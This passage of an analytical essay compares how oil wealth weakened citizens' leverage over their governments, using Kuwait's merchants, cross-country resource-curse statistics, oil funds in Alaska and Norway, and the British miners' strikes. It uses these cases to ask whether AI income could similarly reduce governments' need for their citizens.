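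A committee of merchants decided who could vote. The council's secretary, Khalid al-Adsani, recalled 320 voters, while the British agent reported 150. Some Shi'a families of Iranian origin voted, but no Shi'a won a seat. Alebrahim counts 14 council members, including eight from the National Bloc, most of them merchants from a single district. Nosova counts 15 members and writes that the council's head was Abdullah al-Salim, the sheikh's main rival within the ruling family.

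The council wrote a five-article constitution. The first article declared the nation, through its elected representatives, to be the source of all authority. Others gave the council power to pass laws on the budget, justice and public security, and required its approval for every new treaty or concession. The sheikh refused to sign until young supporters of the council gathered outside its meetings and painted slogans on the town walls.

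The council then founded a police force, built three schools and cancelled several private monopolies. It wrote to oil companies and asked the sheikh to hand over his official documents and a store of weapons. It also repealed the pearl tax, which supplied a third of the government's revenue. The merchants stood to gain from the repeal, but the tax was one of the main reasons the government still needed them. Losing that leverage would hardly have mattered if the council had won control of the oil money. Because it didn't, the repeal probably left the government more dependent on oil revenue, which the merchants couldn't withhold.

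Nosova thinks the attempt to control oil concessions brought the council down. Sheikh Ahmad dissolved it on 21 December 1938. Merchants closed their shops in a general strike, and the council's supporters held the palace where the state kept its arms. But the sheikh's family armed Bedouin tribesmen, and villagers came into town by lorry to help the family retake control. A new election, with 400 voters and 20 seats, returned all the old members. The sheikh then proposed a constitution that would have limited the council to giving advice. He closed the second council in March 1939 and held no more elections. His forces killed supporters of the movement, and council members spent four years in prison.

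Alebrahim uses the council's minutes to argue that historians have paid too much attention to sheikhs and merchants. Students and other young people helped force the sheikh to sign the constitution, and some of them ran the police and the ports for the council. Shi'a residents, Bedouin and villagers helped defeat it. Many Shi'a had good reason to oppose the council, which had stopped immigration from Iran, dismissed a number of workers and cancelled concessions that mostly employed non-Arabs. Immigrants from Iran numbered about 10,000 by 1938, far more than the council's few hundred voters. The Bedouin and villagers had fought for the Al Sabah for decades, and some had married into the family. Britain's agent approved of the council's dissolution and offered to help with force if there was unrest.

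Oil revenue therefore can't fully explain the merchants' defeat. The large revenues were still years away, and the sheikh won because he had armed men and British support. The merchants could close their shops, but they had excluded most of the people who might have fought for them. Alebrahim's evidence suggests that an institution may lose bargaining power by representing too few people, even before the other side finds a substitute.

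The political scientist Jill Crystal (1990), in *Kuwait on the eve of oil*, dates the peak of the merchants' influence to 1938, just as oil arrived. The merchants were better organised by then, but the pearl trade had already collapsed, so the economic basis of their influence was probably weaker than in 1909.

### Wealth in exchange for power

Crystal's *State formation and oil* (1990) gives the best-known rentier account of what followed in Kuwait. It describes a tacit arrangement between the rulers and the merchant families, "a trade of wealth for formal power", in which the merchants withdrew from formal politics and the rulers made sure they prospered.

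Oil exports began in 1946, and in 1951 Kuwait negotiated an equal split of the profits with the foreign oil company. Government revenue rose from 7.5 million dinars that year to almost 35 million in 1952. This was more than customs duties and merchants' loans could plausibly have raised, so the ruler no longer had to ask merchants for money.

In the 1950s the government began using the money to provide free health care, education and housing directly to the population. It also became the main employer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Debt, Decree, and Development* (2025) puts the public sector's share of employment at 85 per cent, presumably leaving out migrant workers. Families that had depended on merchants for work could now depend on the state.

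Crystal (1990), in *Kuwait after oil*, explains that the ruler replaced the merchants as allies with his own relatives and with supporters in the wider population. Earlier rulers had relied on their families as little as possible, and Mubarak had given no executive powers even to his own sons. But in the 1950s, members of the family ran health, the municipality, the military and much of the development spending.

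The merchants' compensation came last, and they had to press for it. At first, five British companies had nearly all the construction contracts. The government was also buying land at very inflated prices, partly to distribute oil money, and members of the ruling family received over 60 per cent of the payments between 1951 and 1953. The merchants complained to the new ruler, Abdullah al-Salim, who had headed the 1938 council. In 1953 the government began making the British companies compete for some contracts, which let more merchants become local partners of foreign firms. The ruler also pressed the oil company to buy from Kuwaiti suppliers. Merchants made up 14.6 per cent of those who benefited from the land purchases in 1953, 48 per cent in 1954 and 79 per cent in 1961.

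The merchants grew richer, but the source of their wealth changed. In 1909 the ruler depended on merchants who could earn their living in another port. By the late 1950s many merchants depended on the ruler for contracts and land sales, which he could have given to somebody else. A merchant who left for Bahrain in protest would have lost a lot of money and cost the government very little.

Kuwait's case shows that a group can become wealthier while losing its say. This is close to the milder of the two futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Anyone who judged the merchants' power in 1960 by their wealth alone would have concluded that oil had increased it.

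The simplest version of the argument doesn't easily explain why the ruler paid the merchants so much if he no longer needed them. Part of the reason may be that oil had made the payments easy to afford. But while oil had ended his need for the merchants' money, he still had reason to want their political support, because they could cause trouble. In the 1950s they gave money to the Movement of Arab Nationalists, which wanted full independence from Britain and an elected assembly, and they used their access to the ruler to pass on its demands. In 1959 about 20,000 people attended a celebration at which one of the movement's leaders attacked the Al Sabah, and the government responded by closing clubs and newspapers.

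### How far the merchants withdrew

Nosova doubts that the merchants gave up as much as Crystal's account suggests. She finds that some merchant families have been continuously active in parliamentary politics, sometimes siding with the opposition, and that merchants still had powerful means of influencing economic policy in 2016. She attributes this to Kuwait's parliament, which gave merchants a place to use their money and connections, though families used it differently depending on their interests.

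Evidence from other Gulf states supports her point that oil does not determine everything. Merchants in Qatar had never been a strong political force, and the ruling family absorbed them after oil. In Oman, leading businessmen hold high government posts and considerably influence policy. All these countries had oil, so the differences must come partly from earlier history and from the institutions each country built.

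The merchants' record in Kuwait's early parliament suggests that their remaining influence was less secure. They and their nationalist allies won at least 13 seats in the first election, in 1963, and several joined the cabinet the next year. A rival sheikh then had his supporters in the assembly demand the cabinet's resignation, citing a constitutional ban on ministers engaging in business. In 1967 the government rigged the election, and the new parliament contained hardly any nationalists or merchants allied with them. The merchants remained wealthy throughout, but they no longer had a way to punish the government for excluding them.

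Okruhlik disputes a different part of the theory, the idea that governments can buy quiet with oil money. She argues, mainly from the case of Saudi Arabia, that the spending itself created opposition. Some groups received far more than others, which caused resentment, and the money also gave people the means to organise. The Saudi government kept funding Islamic universities in the 1980s while it cut other programmes, and those universities became early centres of opposition. Oil money had also created a new class of businessmen and a large bureaucracy, often linked by family, and they resisted together when the government tried to restructure the economy. Shi'a workers in the oil-producing Eastern Province had received little of the money, and neglect led to riots there in 1979 and 1980.

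This is good evidence that people in rentier states keep making political demands, but weaker evidence that they can win them. In 1991, 453 Saudi scholars, judges and professors petitioned the king for reforms that included a consultative assembly and a fairer distribution of wealth. King Fahd cancelled two years of mortgage payments, at a cost of over $1 billion, and the government cut the fee for registering a private car from $280 to $80. Fahd also announced a council, but it gave the petitioners very little power because he would appoint its members, it could only advise him, and he could dissolve it.

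### Why Kuwait kept an assembly

Kuwait had an elected parliament for most of the six decades after 1963, although a government that needs neither taxes nor labour from its citizens should have little use for one. The parliament had real power. According to the Arab Reform Initiative's *With Parliamentary Suspension, Kuwait Has More to Gain Than Lose*, its members could pass laws, summon ministers for questioning, hold votes of no confidence and debate the budget. In 1965 they refused to ratify a royalty agreement with the oil companies.

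Nosova favours an explanation by the political scientist Michael Herb. When Kuwait became independent in 1961, Iraq immediately claimed it as a province. The ruler needed support at home and recognition abroad, and he could not count on money to secure either. He sent a delegation that included merchants to other Arab countries, offering investments in return for backing, and some of the hosts complained that Kuwait had no representative body. Merchants and nationalists had been demanding one for years. Now that the ruler needed their consent, he called an election. According to Nosova, Crystal adds another motive, that the rulers could use parliament to counterbalance the merchants.

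Herb's explanation still fits the argument about need, because oil had replaced the merchants' money but couldn't replace people willing to say they weren't Iraqi. A government that can replace nearly everything its citizens supply may still need one thing from them in an emergency.

That need was not constant, and the assembly did not sit continuously. The emir suspended it in 1976. Newspapers and civil-society organisations protested, and New Lines Magazine's *Speculation Is Rife About the Future of Kuwait's Parliament* says public pressure continued until the government restored the assembly, although the emir tried to limit its influence. A second suspension lasted from 1986 until 1992, after Iraq's occupation of Kuwait had ended. The Soufan Center counts these as Kuwait's longest suspensions. Rulers could evidently govern for years without an assembly, but they restored it both times.

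### The suspension of 2024

By the 2010s the assembly and the government quarrelled mainly over how to spend oil money, which still supplied over 90 per cent of revenue. Many voters elected members who promised to protect public jobs and subsidies. The assembly blocked cuts to both and resisted a value-added tax. Oil prices had fallen, and the government was running down its reserves to cover deficits, but the assembly refused to renew a law allowing it to borrow, which had expired in 2017. Some members feared that ministers would waste the loans. Much of this was, in Luciani's terms, a struggle over shares of the rent, but the assembly was also making the government do without loans it badly wanted.

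Emir Mishal, who came to power in December 2023, dissolved the assembly in February 2024 and called an election for April. The opposition won 29 of the 50 seats. On 10 May he suspended the new assembly and seven articles of the constitution for up to four years, according to the Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*. He and the cabinet took over the assembly's powers, The National reported in *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends some constitutional articles* (2024). He blamed political deadlock for holding back reform, and many Kuwaitis agreed that the assembly had worked badly.

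In March 2025 the emir obtained by decree what the assembly had refused for years, a new debt ceiling of 30 billion dinars (about $97 billion). In 1909 Sheikh Mubarak could not have brought the pearl merchants back to Kuwait by decree, because he needed something they could physically take away. The assembly's power to refuse a loan, by contrast, existed only in law, which the emir had suspended.

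Public opposition was limited, and foreign governments gave him little reason to reconsider. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found no official American comment for or against the suspension, and the president of the United Arab Emirates reportedly praised it in private. In 1961, by contrast, other states' complaints about Kuwait's lack of a parliament had helped to create one.

The emir had also promised a committee to review the constitution within six months. By November 2025, more than a year after the suspension, none had formed, and Gulf House described the prospects for constitutional reform as unclear. In June 2026 the Constitutional Court upheld a law suspending the assembly's internal rules, according to Al-Jarida's *«الدستورية» تحصن قانون تعليق العمل باللائحة الداخلية لمجلس الأمة* (2026).

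The assembly had not returned by late 2026, and the government was punishing some of its former members. In September the country's highest appeal court sentenced several of them to prison. One case concerned posts criticising the compulsory collection of fingerprints and facial scans. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) lists three-year sentences for Musallam al-Barrak, Salem al-Namlan and Muhannad al-Sayer, on charges that included spreading false or malicious news. The court convicted twelve other former members but did not sentence them. Three days later another court upheld an eight-year sentence for Mohammed al-Mutairi.

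The government has also been reducing the electorate. It has taken citizenship from as many as 42,000 people, or 2.7 per cent of citizens, including political opponents and members of tribes linked to the opposition. In August 2026 it approved amendments to the citizenship law (The National, *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights*, 2026). Under the resulting decree, naturalised citizens can neither vote nor stand for election (Arab Times, *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run*, 2026). The four-year limit on the suspension runs out in May 2028. If the emir then calls an election, many people who could vote in 2024 will be unable to.

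## Oil revenue and democracy across many countries

Kuwait's merchants may have lost influence for reasons peculiar to Kuwait, so it helps to look at many countries. Political scientists call the claim that oil wealth makes governments less democratic, or keeps them undemocratic, the "political resource curse". *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) was the first statistical test of this claim across countries. A democracy score is only a rough guide to the influence of unions and churches, but it reflects whether people outside the government can restrain or replace their rulers.

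### Ross's equation

Ross used 2,183 annual observations of 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He placed each state on a scale from 0 (a perfect autocracy) to 10 (a full democracy), and tried to predict its score from conditions five years earlier:

Regime(i, t) = a + b₁Oil(i, t−5) + b₂Minerals(i, t−5) + b₃Income(i, t−5) + b₄Islam(i) + b₅OECD(i) + b₆Regime(i, t−5) + year effects

Here i is the country and t is the year. Oil is the value of a country's fuel exports relative to its GDP, and Minerals is the same for ores and metals. Income is the logarithm of GDP per head. Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD marks the older members of a group of mostly rich, industrialised countries. Ross included each country's earlier score so that the equation would capture changes over the five years. The year effects account for worldwide shifts such as the end of the cold war. Each b is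 the difference in score that goes with one more unit of its variable when the others stay the same.

For oil, b₁ was −0.0346, with a standard error of 0.0051, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect depends on the units. Ross's main text describes Oil as a fraction of GDP. In that case a country with fuel exports worth 45 per cent of GDP would have a value of 0.45 and lose less than 0.02 of a point, which is nothing. But his appendix defines Oil as a percentage, and the data fit this, because the variable has a standard deviation of 14.1 and a maximum of 115.6. The loss for such a country, which is roughly where Angola and Kuwait stood in the mid-1990s, is therefore

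45 × 0.0346 ≈ 1.6 points

over five years. Some of the loss carries over into the next five years, because b₆ was 0.253. If exports stayed at 45 per cent of GDP, the country would eventually score about 1.56 ÷ (1 − 0.253), or 2.1 points, below where it would otherwise have been. That is a substantial difference, but not enough by itself to turn a full democracy into a dictatorship.

New oil also makes a country richer, which raises its democracy score. Ross worked out the net effect of a field that exports $10 billion of oil a year from a country of 20 million people. The country would lose 0.93 points if its income per head had been $800, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

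Exports of food and other farm products had no such harmful effect. Ross attributes this to farming employing many more people for the same export earnings, and to most of the money going to private sellers instead of the government. This fits the argument about need quite well, since a government can't collect much from cotton without people to grow it.

### How oil might do it

Ross tested three explanations. The rentier effect is that a government with oil money can tax people lightly, spend heavily to keep them content, and prevent independent groups from forming. The repression effect is that oil pays for soldiers and police. The modernisation effect, which doesn't depend on the government's choices, is that growth from oil may not move people into more specialised jobs and give them more schooling, as economic growth usually does. Those changes make people better at organising and harder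 to replace.

Ross tested each explanation by adding a measure of it to the equation. If the explanation was right, the measure should predict democracy, and the oil coefficient should shrink because the measure would account for part of oil's effect.

| Explanation | Measure added | Higher values went with | Change in size of oil coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes | More democracy | −17% |
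| High spending | Government consumption as a share of GDP | Less democracy | −7% |
| Group formation | Government's share of GDP | Less democracy | None |
| Repression | Military spending as a share of GNP | Less democracy (weak) | −6% |
| Repression | Soldiers as a share of the labour force | Less democracy | +7% |

The evidence is strongest for taxation, but taxation still leaves most of oil's effect unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross looked two or three years after a change in taxes. On repression, oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but didn't have significantly more soldiers, so oil money may have bought equipment or loyalty more than manpower.

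Ross tested eleven measures of modernisation. Democracy was more common where more men worked in industry or services and where more women worked in industry, but less common where more women worked in services. Schooling, life expectancy and urbanisation made no clear difference. He found only weak evidence that oil kept people out of specialised jobs.

### The group-formation effect

The group-formation effect, the part of Ross's theory that directly concerns civil society, is the use of oil money to prevent or absorb social groups independent of the state. One version draws on Barrington Moore's argument that an independent middle class of merchants and industrialists helped bring democracy to England and France. If the government owns the large businesses and hands out the contracts, no such class develops. The other draws on Robert Putnam's argument that civic associations improve democratic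 government. Scholars of Algeria, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states have suggested that oil money stunted such associations.

Scholars disagree about whether oil-rich governments weakened independent groups on purpose. Ruth First found no consistent policy against an independent business class in Libya, but thought the state's own ventures left it little room to grow. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions and set up others that suited them.

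Ross had no good data on associations across countries, so he used the size of government as a stand-in, on the theory that a larger government leaves less room for independent groups. Countries with larger governments did move less towards democracy. But adding government size to the equation left the oil coefficient unchanged, so by Ross's own standard the test doesn't support the idea that oil hinders democracy by crowding out independent groups. He nevertheless counted the result as consistent with the theory.

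Government size is also a poor stand-in for the group-formation effect. Scandinavian countries have large governments and some of the strongest unions in the world, and a small government can easily ban unions. The evidence for the effect therefore comes almost entirely from case studies. The effect also differs from the loss of bargaining power described in earlier sections. A union may still exist and speak freely when nobody needs it, but not after the government has absorbed it. A government with plenty of AI income could absorb associations in the same way, and American charities that already get half their money from government would be an easy place to start.

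### Comparing a country with itself

The result most damaging to Ross's argument is in a footnote, where he reports that neither oil nor minerals had a statistically significant link with democracy once he gave each country a fixed effect.

A country fixed effect is a separate constant for each country that absorbs whatever stays the same there throughout the period, such as geography, colonial history and much of the culture. With fixed effects, the equation compares Saudi Arabia in years of high oil exports with Saudi Arabia in years of lower ones, rather than with Denmark. Haber and Menaldo (2007) explain in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that without fixed effects, researchers in effect assume that Venezuela could have developed like Denmark if it had never found oil.

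The footnote doesn't show that oil is harmless. A country that was both autocratic and rich in oil for the whole period adds very little to a fixed-effects estimate, and 27 years may be too short for institutions to change much. Haber and Menaldo addressed this by collecting data going back to 1800. The version of their study published in 2011 covered 163 countries and used fixed effects for both countries and years. They found no curse, and if anything a slight tendency for oil to go with more democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and saw signs of a curse in only eight.

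In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and replied that most of those two centuries could provide no evidence about oil's effects. No country produced any before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced more than $100 worth per person a year in 2007 dollars. Until the 1970s, seven large Western companies also kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the companies' local operations or forced them to accept worse terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

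If the curse comes from money in the government's hands, it should appear only after this change, and it did. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate, about 1.7 per cent a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.7 per cent for countries without oil, 1.6 per cent for those with it and 0.7 per cent for the largest producers. Andersen and Ross also point out that examining 53 resource-reliant countries one by one can't settle the question, because although many of them became more democratic, countries without oil did so much faster.

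Andersen and Ross still found the post-1980 effect when they used country fixed effects, which addresses the point in the footnote. But the effect was modest, as they estimate that oil explains about 3 per cent of the variation over time in oil producers' democracy scores after 1984. They also had no reliable country-by-country data on nationalisation, and acknowledge that they can't prove nationalisation caused the effect.

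Later work has not settled the dispute. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, and researchers usually drop any observation with a missing figure, so the samples in nearly all of these studies contain too many democracies. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, Lall filled each gap with several plausible values estimated from the rest of the data, then combined the results. This supported Andersen and Ross's finding of a curse since the 1970s but undermined Ross's original result from 2001.

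Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, came to the opposite conclusion about the later period. They studied 61 oil producers between 1974 and 2008, let the effect of oil differ from country to country, and found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy, even after 1980. But their method only works for countries whose scores change, so for the most widely used measure they had to drop Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. If oil works mainly by preventing change, this excluded the countries where its effect was strongest.

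Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, argue that the theory predicts that oil revenue prevents change. They counted each country as either a democracy or an autocracy, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Dependence on oil and other resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Lall, however, finds that oil revenue has destabilised democracies since 1980.

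Oil revenue seems to have helped autocrats stay in power since governments gained control of it. Its effect on established democracies is uncertain, but may be more relevant to AI because the leading AI companies outside China are mostly in democracies.

### When oil production falls

When a substitute for people's contributions runs out, people should regain some of their influence. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) tested something close to this in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*. They identified 36 countries where oil production per person had peaked and then declined for at least ten years, and tracked democracy from ten years before the peak to twenty years after it. They measured democracy with an index from 0 to 1 that covers fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association.

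Before the peak, the countries' scores followed the average trend among oil producers. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 percentage points above that trend. The gain was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. It was about 20 points in the six of these that produced the most oil per person, though six countries are too few for much confidence. The order of events also fits the theory. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 per cent of GDP after ten years. Protests for democracy increased, elections became more competitive, and governments did not respond with more violence.

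This is probably the best evidence that the need for revenue affects how governments treat people, because the exact year of a peak is hard to predict. Still, some of the gains look like coincidences. Hungary and the United States had some of the largest gains, but the collapse of communism more obviously explains Hungary's, and the United States was already a democracy. The result did hold when Andersen and colleagues left out any single country, and when they left out 13 countries where a coup, war or other upheaval happened near the peak.

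The result also depends on the comparison group. Compared with countries without oil, those that peaked after 1980 fell steadily further behind until the peak, then stopped losing ground but did not catch up. Losing oil revenue may therefore stop the damage without undoing it. Nobody expects AI systems to run out as oil does, so AI has no obvious equivalent of a peak.

### Countries that exist because of oil

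In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that the curse is mostly a feature of the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it partly reflects survivorship bias, because researchers can observe only the states that lasted. Small principalities with oil, such as Qatar, became independent and appear in the data as rich autocracies. Similar places without oil were mostly absorbed by larger neighbours, so datasets of countries omit them. The British-protected sultanates around Aden, for example, became part of South Yemen in 1967. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they find no evidence of a political resource curse. They think oil may even have helped some new democracies, and note that Mexico and Indonesia both democratised at the end of the twentieth century despite being major producers.

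*Colonial origins of the resource curse* raises the same issue for Brunei, another small and very rich monarchy, by starting its account with the first oil exploration under colonial rule. Brunei might easily have joined Malaysia in 1963, and would then appear in the data only as a small part of a larger country.

Ross's own figures partly support this criticism. When he added a marker for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, the oil coefficient shrank by about 60 per cent, although it remained statistically significant. But Andersen and colleagues found almost the same rise in democracy after peak oil when they left out their most and least democratic countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman. So the Gulf probably accounts for much of the oil curse but not all of it. Even in the Gulf, if oil preserved a ruling family's state, it affected who holds power, both by keeping neighbours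 out and by making the family less dependent on its taxpayers.

### Neglect and generosity

Gulf monarchies such as Kuwait gave their citizens generous services but very little say in government. Norway also provided generous services, and it remained a democracy. The "intelligence curse" thesis instead predicts that governments will neglect citizens whose work they don't need.

A 2026 paper on token taxes, which would charge AI companies for each token (a small chunk of text) their models process, goes much further and states that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Official data contradict this. The United Nations Development Programme places both countries in its highest category of human development, and life expectancy in each is close to 80. World Bank figures put GDP per head at roughly $20,000 in Oman and above $30,000 in Saudi Arabia. Both countries have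 poor citizens, and averages can hide a lot of hardship, but life expectancy would hardly be that high if most people were destitute.

The mistake makes the danger look easier to detect than it is. The first sign might be a generous new benefit if AI weakened people's bargaining power the way oil did in the Gulf.

### How far AI resembles oil

Unlike an oil field, an AI company can escape a tax by moving abroad, taking almost everything except its data centres. A country with no large AI company would be more like an oil importer. It would send money abroad to pay for AI, and its government would still depend on whatever taxes its citizens could pay.

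Ownership may be the most important difference. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little harm to democracy when private companies kept most of the profits. The leading American AI companies are private, and governments receive only a modest share of what they earn. In this respect they resemble the oil industry of the 1950s more than that of the 1980s. This is only partly reassuring, because a company with enormous profits can influence a government without being part of it, and the oil companies of the 1950s mostly lobbied far from the countries where they drilled.

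Oil states also sell mainly to foreigners, so a Kuwaiti household could not hurt the government by refusing to buy its oil. AI companies also sell to households and businesses at home, so domestic customers could in principle boycott them. That leverage would shrink if most customers were other firms run largely by AI.

The comparison with oil is least reassuring on jobs. Oil states still needed people to teach children and drive buses, and those with larger populations than the Gulf monarchies, such as Iran, relied on their own people for this work. They also needed workers to produce the oil. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the shah, who had one of the best-equipped armies in the region. AI could do much of this work, as well as some of the work of running AI. Studies of oil can't measure what would happen then, because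 no oil state has ever been able to replace so much human work.

### Taxing AI and paying citizens

Many people who worry about AI and jobs propose taxing AI companies and paying the money to citizens. A token tax is one way to raise the money, and it is attractive because a government could charge it on use within its borders, wherever the company keeps its computers. If most people could no longer earn a living, a policy like this would be hard to avoid.

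The government would then depend on AI income. Much as nationalisation did with oil, the tax would move profits from companies to the state. If AI companies paid four fifths of a government's revenue, even a complete tax strike by households would cost it only a fifth. Kulveit and colleagues see this risk in redistribution. It is a reason to design the payments carefully rather than oppose them, because leaving all the money with the companies also has obvious problems.

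Alaska has the best-known payment of this kind. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The constitution stops politicians from spending the principal, but it doesn't guarantee the dividend. For a long time the dividend's popularity protected it. In 1999, for example, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government.

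Then oil prices fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation like any other spending. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula required. Alaska has no state income tax, so legislators had to weigh the dividend against schools and other services, or against a new tax that few people wanted.

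Alaska's experience suggests that constitutional protection for a fund is more reliable than public support for the payments it makes. Paying everyone the same amount also helps, because a government then can't quietly stop paying its opponents. But it can still change who counts as a citizen, as Kuwait has done.

Norway protects its oil money without sending cheques to individuals. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad, and since 2001 a guideline has limited what it may spend from the fund to the expected real return, which it now estimates at 3 per cent a year. The guideline isn't part of the constitution, and any parliamentary majority could drop it. Successive parliaments have kept to it fairly well, watched by a free press and by voters who can remove them.

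Wiens and colleagues attribute Norway's success to timing, because its democratic institutions were in place before the oil arrived. Countries that are already democratic when AI income arrives might not have the same advantage, because Norway's government still needed its people after the oil arrived. Norway's oil fund covers perhaps a quarter of government spending in a typical recent year, and most of the rest comes from taxes on a population that mostly works. About half of Norwegian employees belong to a union, and a strike by nurses or ferry crews still causes the government trouble that oil money can't immediately fix.

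## British coal miners and the switch to other fuels

Oil revenue can weaken people's bargaining power, and so can the use of oil as a fuel, because it reduces a country's need for coal miners. In *Carbon democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) criticises research on the oil curse for studying the money and ignoring how people extract, move and burn the oil. He argues that coal helped create mass democracy because it let workers cut off a country's energy, and that oil took much of this power away.

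### Coal and oil as workplaces

Most good coal came from a few places, such as northern England, South Wales, the Ruhr and Appalachia. By the end of the nineteenth century, it travelled to factories and cities through a small number of railways, canals and ports. Miners, railwaymen and dockers therefore controlled bottlenecks in the supply. Miners were also hard to supervise, since a pair usually worked a section of the seam alone and decided where to cut. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in a major industry. Mitchell thinks the threat of such strikes helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting welfare programmes and universal suffrage.

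Strikers can disrupt oil supplies less easily than coal supplies. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so it takes fewer workers to produce the same energy, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines do much of the work that railwaymen did for coal, and an oil-fired engine needs no stoker. Oil is also light enough to ship cheaply across oceans. From the 1920s onwards, producers exported 60 to 80 per cent of it, compared with about 15 per cent of coal. Tankers often left port without a final destination, so if workers at one oilfield went on strike, the company could send ships from another. Mitchell compares coal's routes to a tree, where everything passes through the trunk, and oil's to an electrical grid, where the flow can switch to another path.

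Mitchell also argues that some of the switch was deliberate. After the Second World War, American planners sent scarce steel to the Persian Gulf for a pipeline that would carry Saudi oil towards Europe, partly to weaken Europe's coal miners.

Oil workers have organised some very effective strikes, many of which Mitchell himself describes, and this is one difficulty for the argument. In Iraq in 1948, strikers shut a pumping station that supplied petrol to the other stations on the pipeline. They held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food. Oil had bottlenecks too, and those strikers lost because the company was willing to use force. Iran's oil workers did far better in 1978.

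Coal has not reliably produced democracy or strong unions. The Nazis destroyed Germany's unions while the country ran on coal, and China now burns more than half the world's coal and has no independent unions. Denmark developed a democracy and a powerful labour movement while importing most of its coal. These cases support Mitchell's own view that a country's fuel does not determine its politics.

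British miners also lost badly in 1926, when the country had almost no other fuel. Other unions supported them with a general strike but gave up after nine days, and the miners held out for about seven months before they accepted longer hours and lower pay. So the physical argument seems right about where workers could apply pressure, but we can't use it to predict whether they would succeed. Smith-Nonini and Nonini (2014), in *Fueling the neoliberal turn*, report that Mitchell dates the miners' leverage from the late nineteenth century to the 1970s. Britain is a good place to study how that leverage ended, because the same union fought the same employer three times in thirteen years.

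### The victories of 1972 and 1974

The National Union of Mineworkers (NUM) looked weak at the start of 1972. Coal had supplied 73.7 per cent of Britain's energy in 1960 but only 46.6 per cent in 1970, according to *The 1972 Miners’ Strike* (Phillips, 2006). The state-owned National Coal Board had cut its workforce from 517,000 to 281,500 in eight years. But power stations still generated roughly two-thirds of their electricity from coal.

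The union's 280,000 members stopped work on 9 January in a dispute over pay. Edward Heath's Conservative government was ready for a strike of about six weeks. Officials thought pickets at the power stations would achieve little, because most of the coal stocks were already inside.

They had overlooked the other supplies a power station needs. Hughes (2012), in *Governing in Hard Times*, explains that the stations used oil to light their boilers, and some had to burn it continuously because their coal was poor. The pickets stopped deliveries of coal, oil and hydrogen. They could do this because the Trades Union Congress had agreed that members of other unions would not cross a miners' picket line. Train drivers refused to pass under a bridge where miners had hung a banner. Kent miners turned a Thames pleasure steamer into a floating picket, which gave dockers a reason not to unload fuel. Two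 weeks into the strike, the head of the electricity board warned that power cuts could be needed within a week.

The stockpile was meant to replace the coal miners had stopped digging, but it was useless without deliveries, which other workers could refuse to make. In February the government declared a state of emergency and asked a judge, Lord Wilberforce, to investigate the miners' pay. He recommended a normal rise of around 8 per cent and a further 11 to 13 per cent to improve their position relative to other workers. The miners won extra concessions before ending their strike after seven weeks.

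The miners were in an even stronger position by the next dispute, because oil had become scarce. Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. The miners began an overtime ban on 12 November, which reduced coal output while they went on earning their basic pay. To save electricity, the government limited most of industry to three days' power a week from January. The full strike began on 10 February 1974. Heath called an election over who governed Britain, and lost. The new Labour government agreed to a large pay rise, and the miners returned after about four weeks.

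### How the government prepared

Leading Conservatives doubted that any government could beat the miners. Lord Carrington, who led a party inquiry in the mid-1970s, concluded that "if you could not win, then you should not try".

A second party committee, under the MP Nicholas Ridley, was more combative. In a confidential annex to the Nationalised Industries Policy Group's *Ridley Report* (1977), its members named coal as the likeliest place for a confrontation with a future Conservative government. They recommended:

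- building up coal stocks, especially at power stations
- planning for imports at short notice
- encouraging haulage companies to recruit non-union drivers
- equipping power stations to burn either coal or oil
- cutting off state money to strikers
- creating a large, mobile squad of police to deal with violent picketing.

The annex was leaked to *The Economist* in 1978. Much of its list resembles what happened in 1984. Saville (1985) argued that Margaret Thatcher's government had begun to carry out the list within a year of taking office in 1979.

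Vinen (2019), in *A War of Position*, used government papers released since 2010 to argue against this view. He found little evidence that ministers consulted the report once in power, and Conservative headquarters had trouble finding a copy. Ridley's group had also hoped to avoid a fight over coal by paying miners well and provoking a battle in some weaker industry. Vinen's account better fits the events of February 1981, when miners began walking out over a list of pits the coal board wanted to close and ministers dropped the closures within a week.

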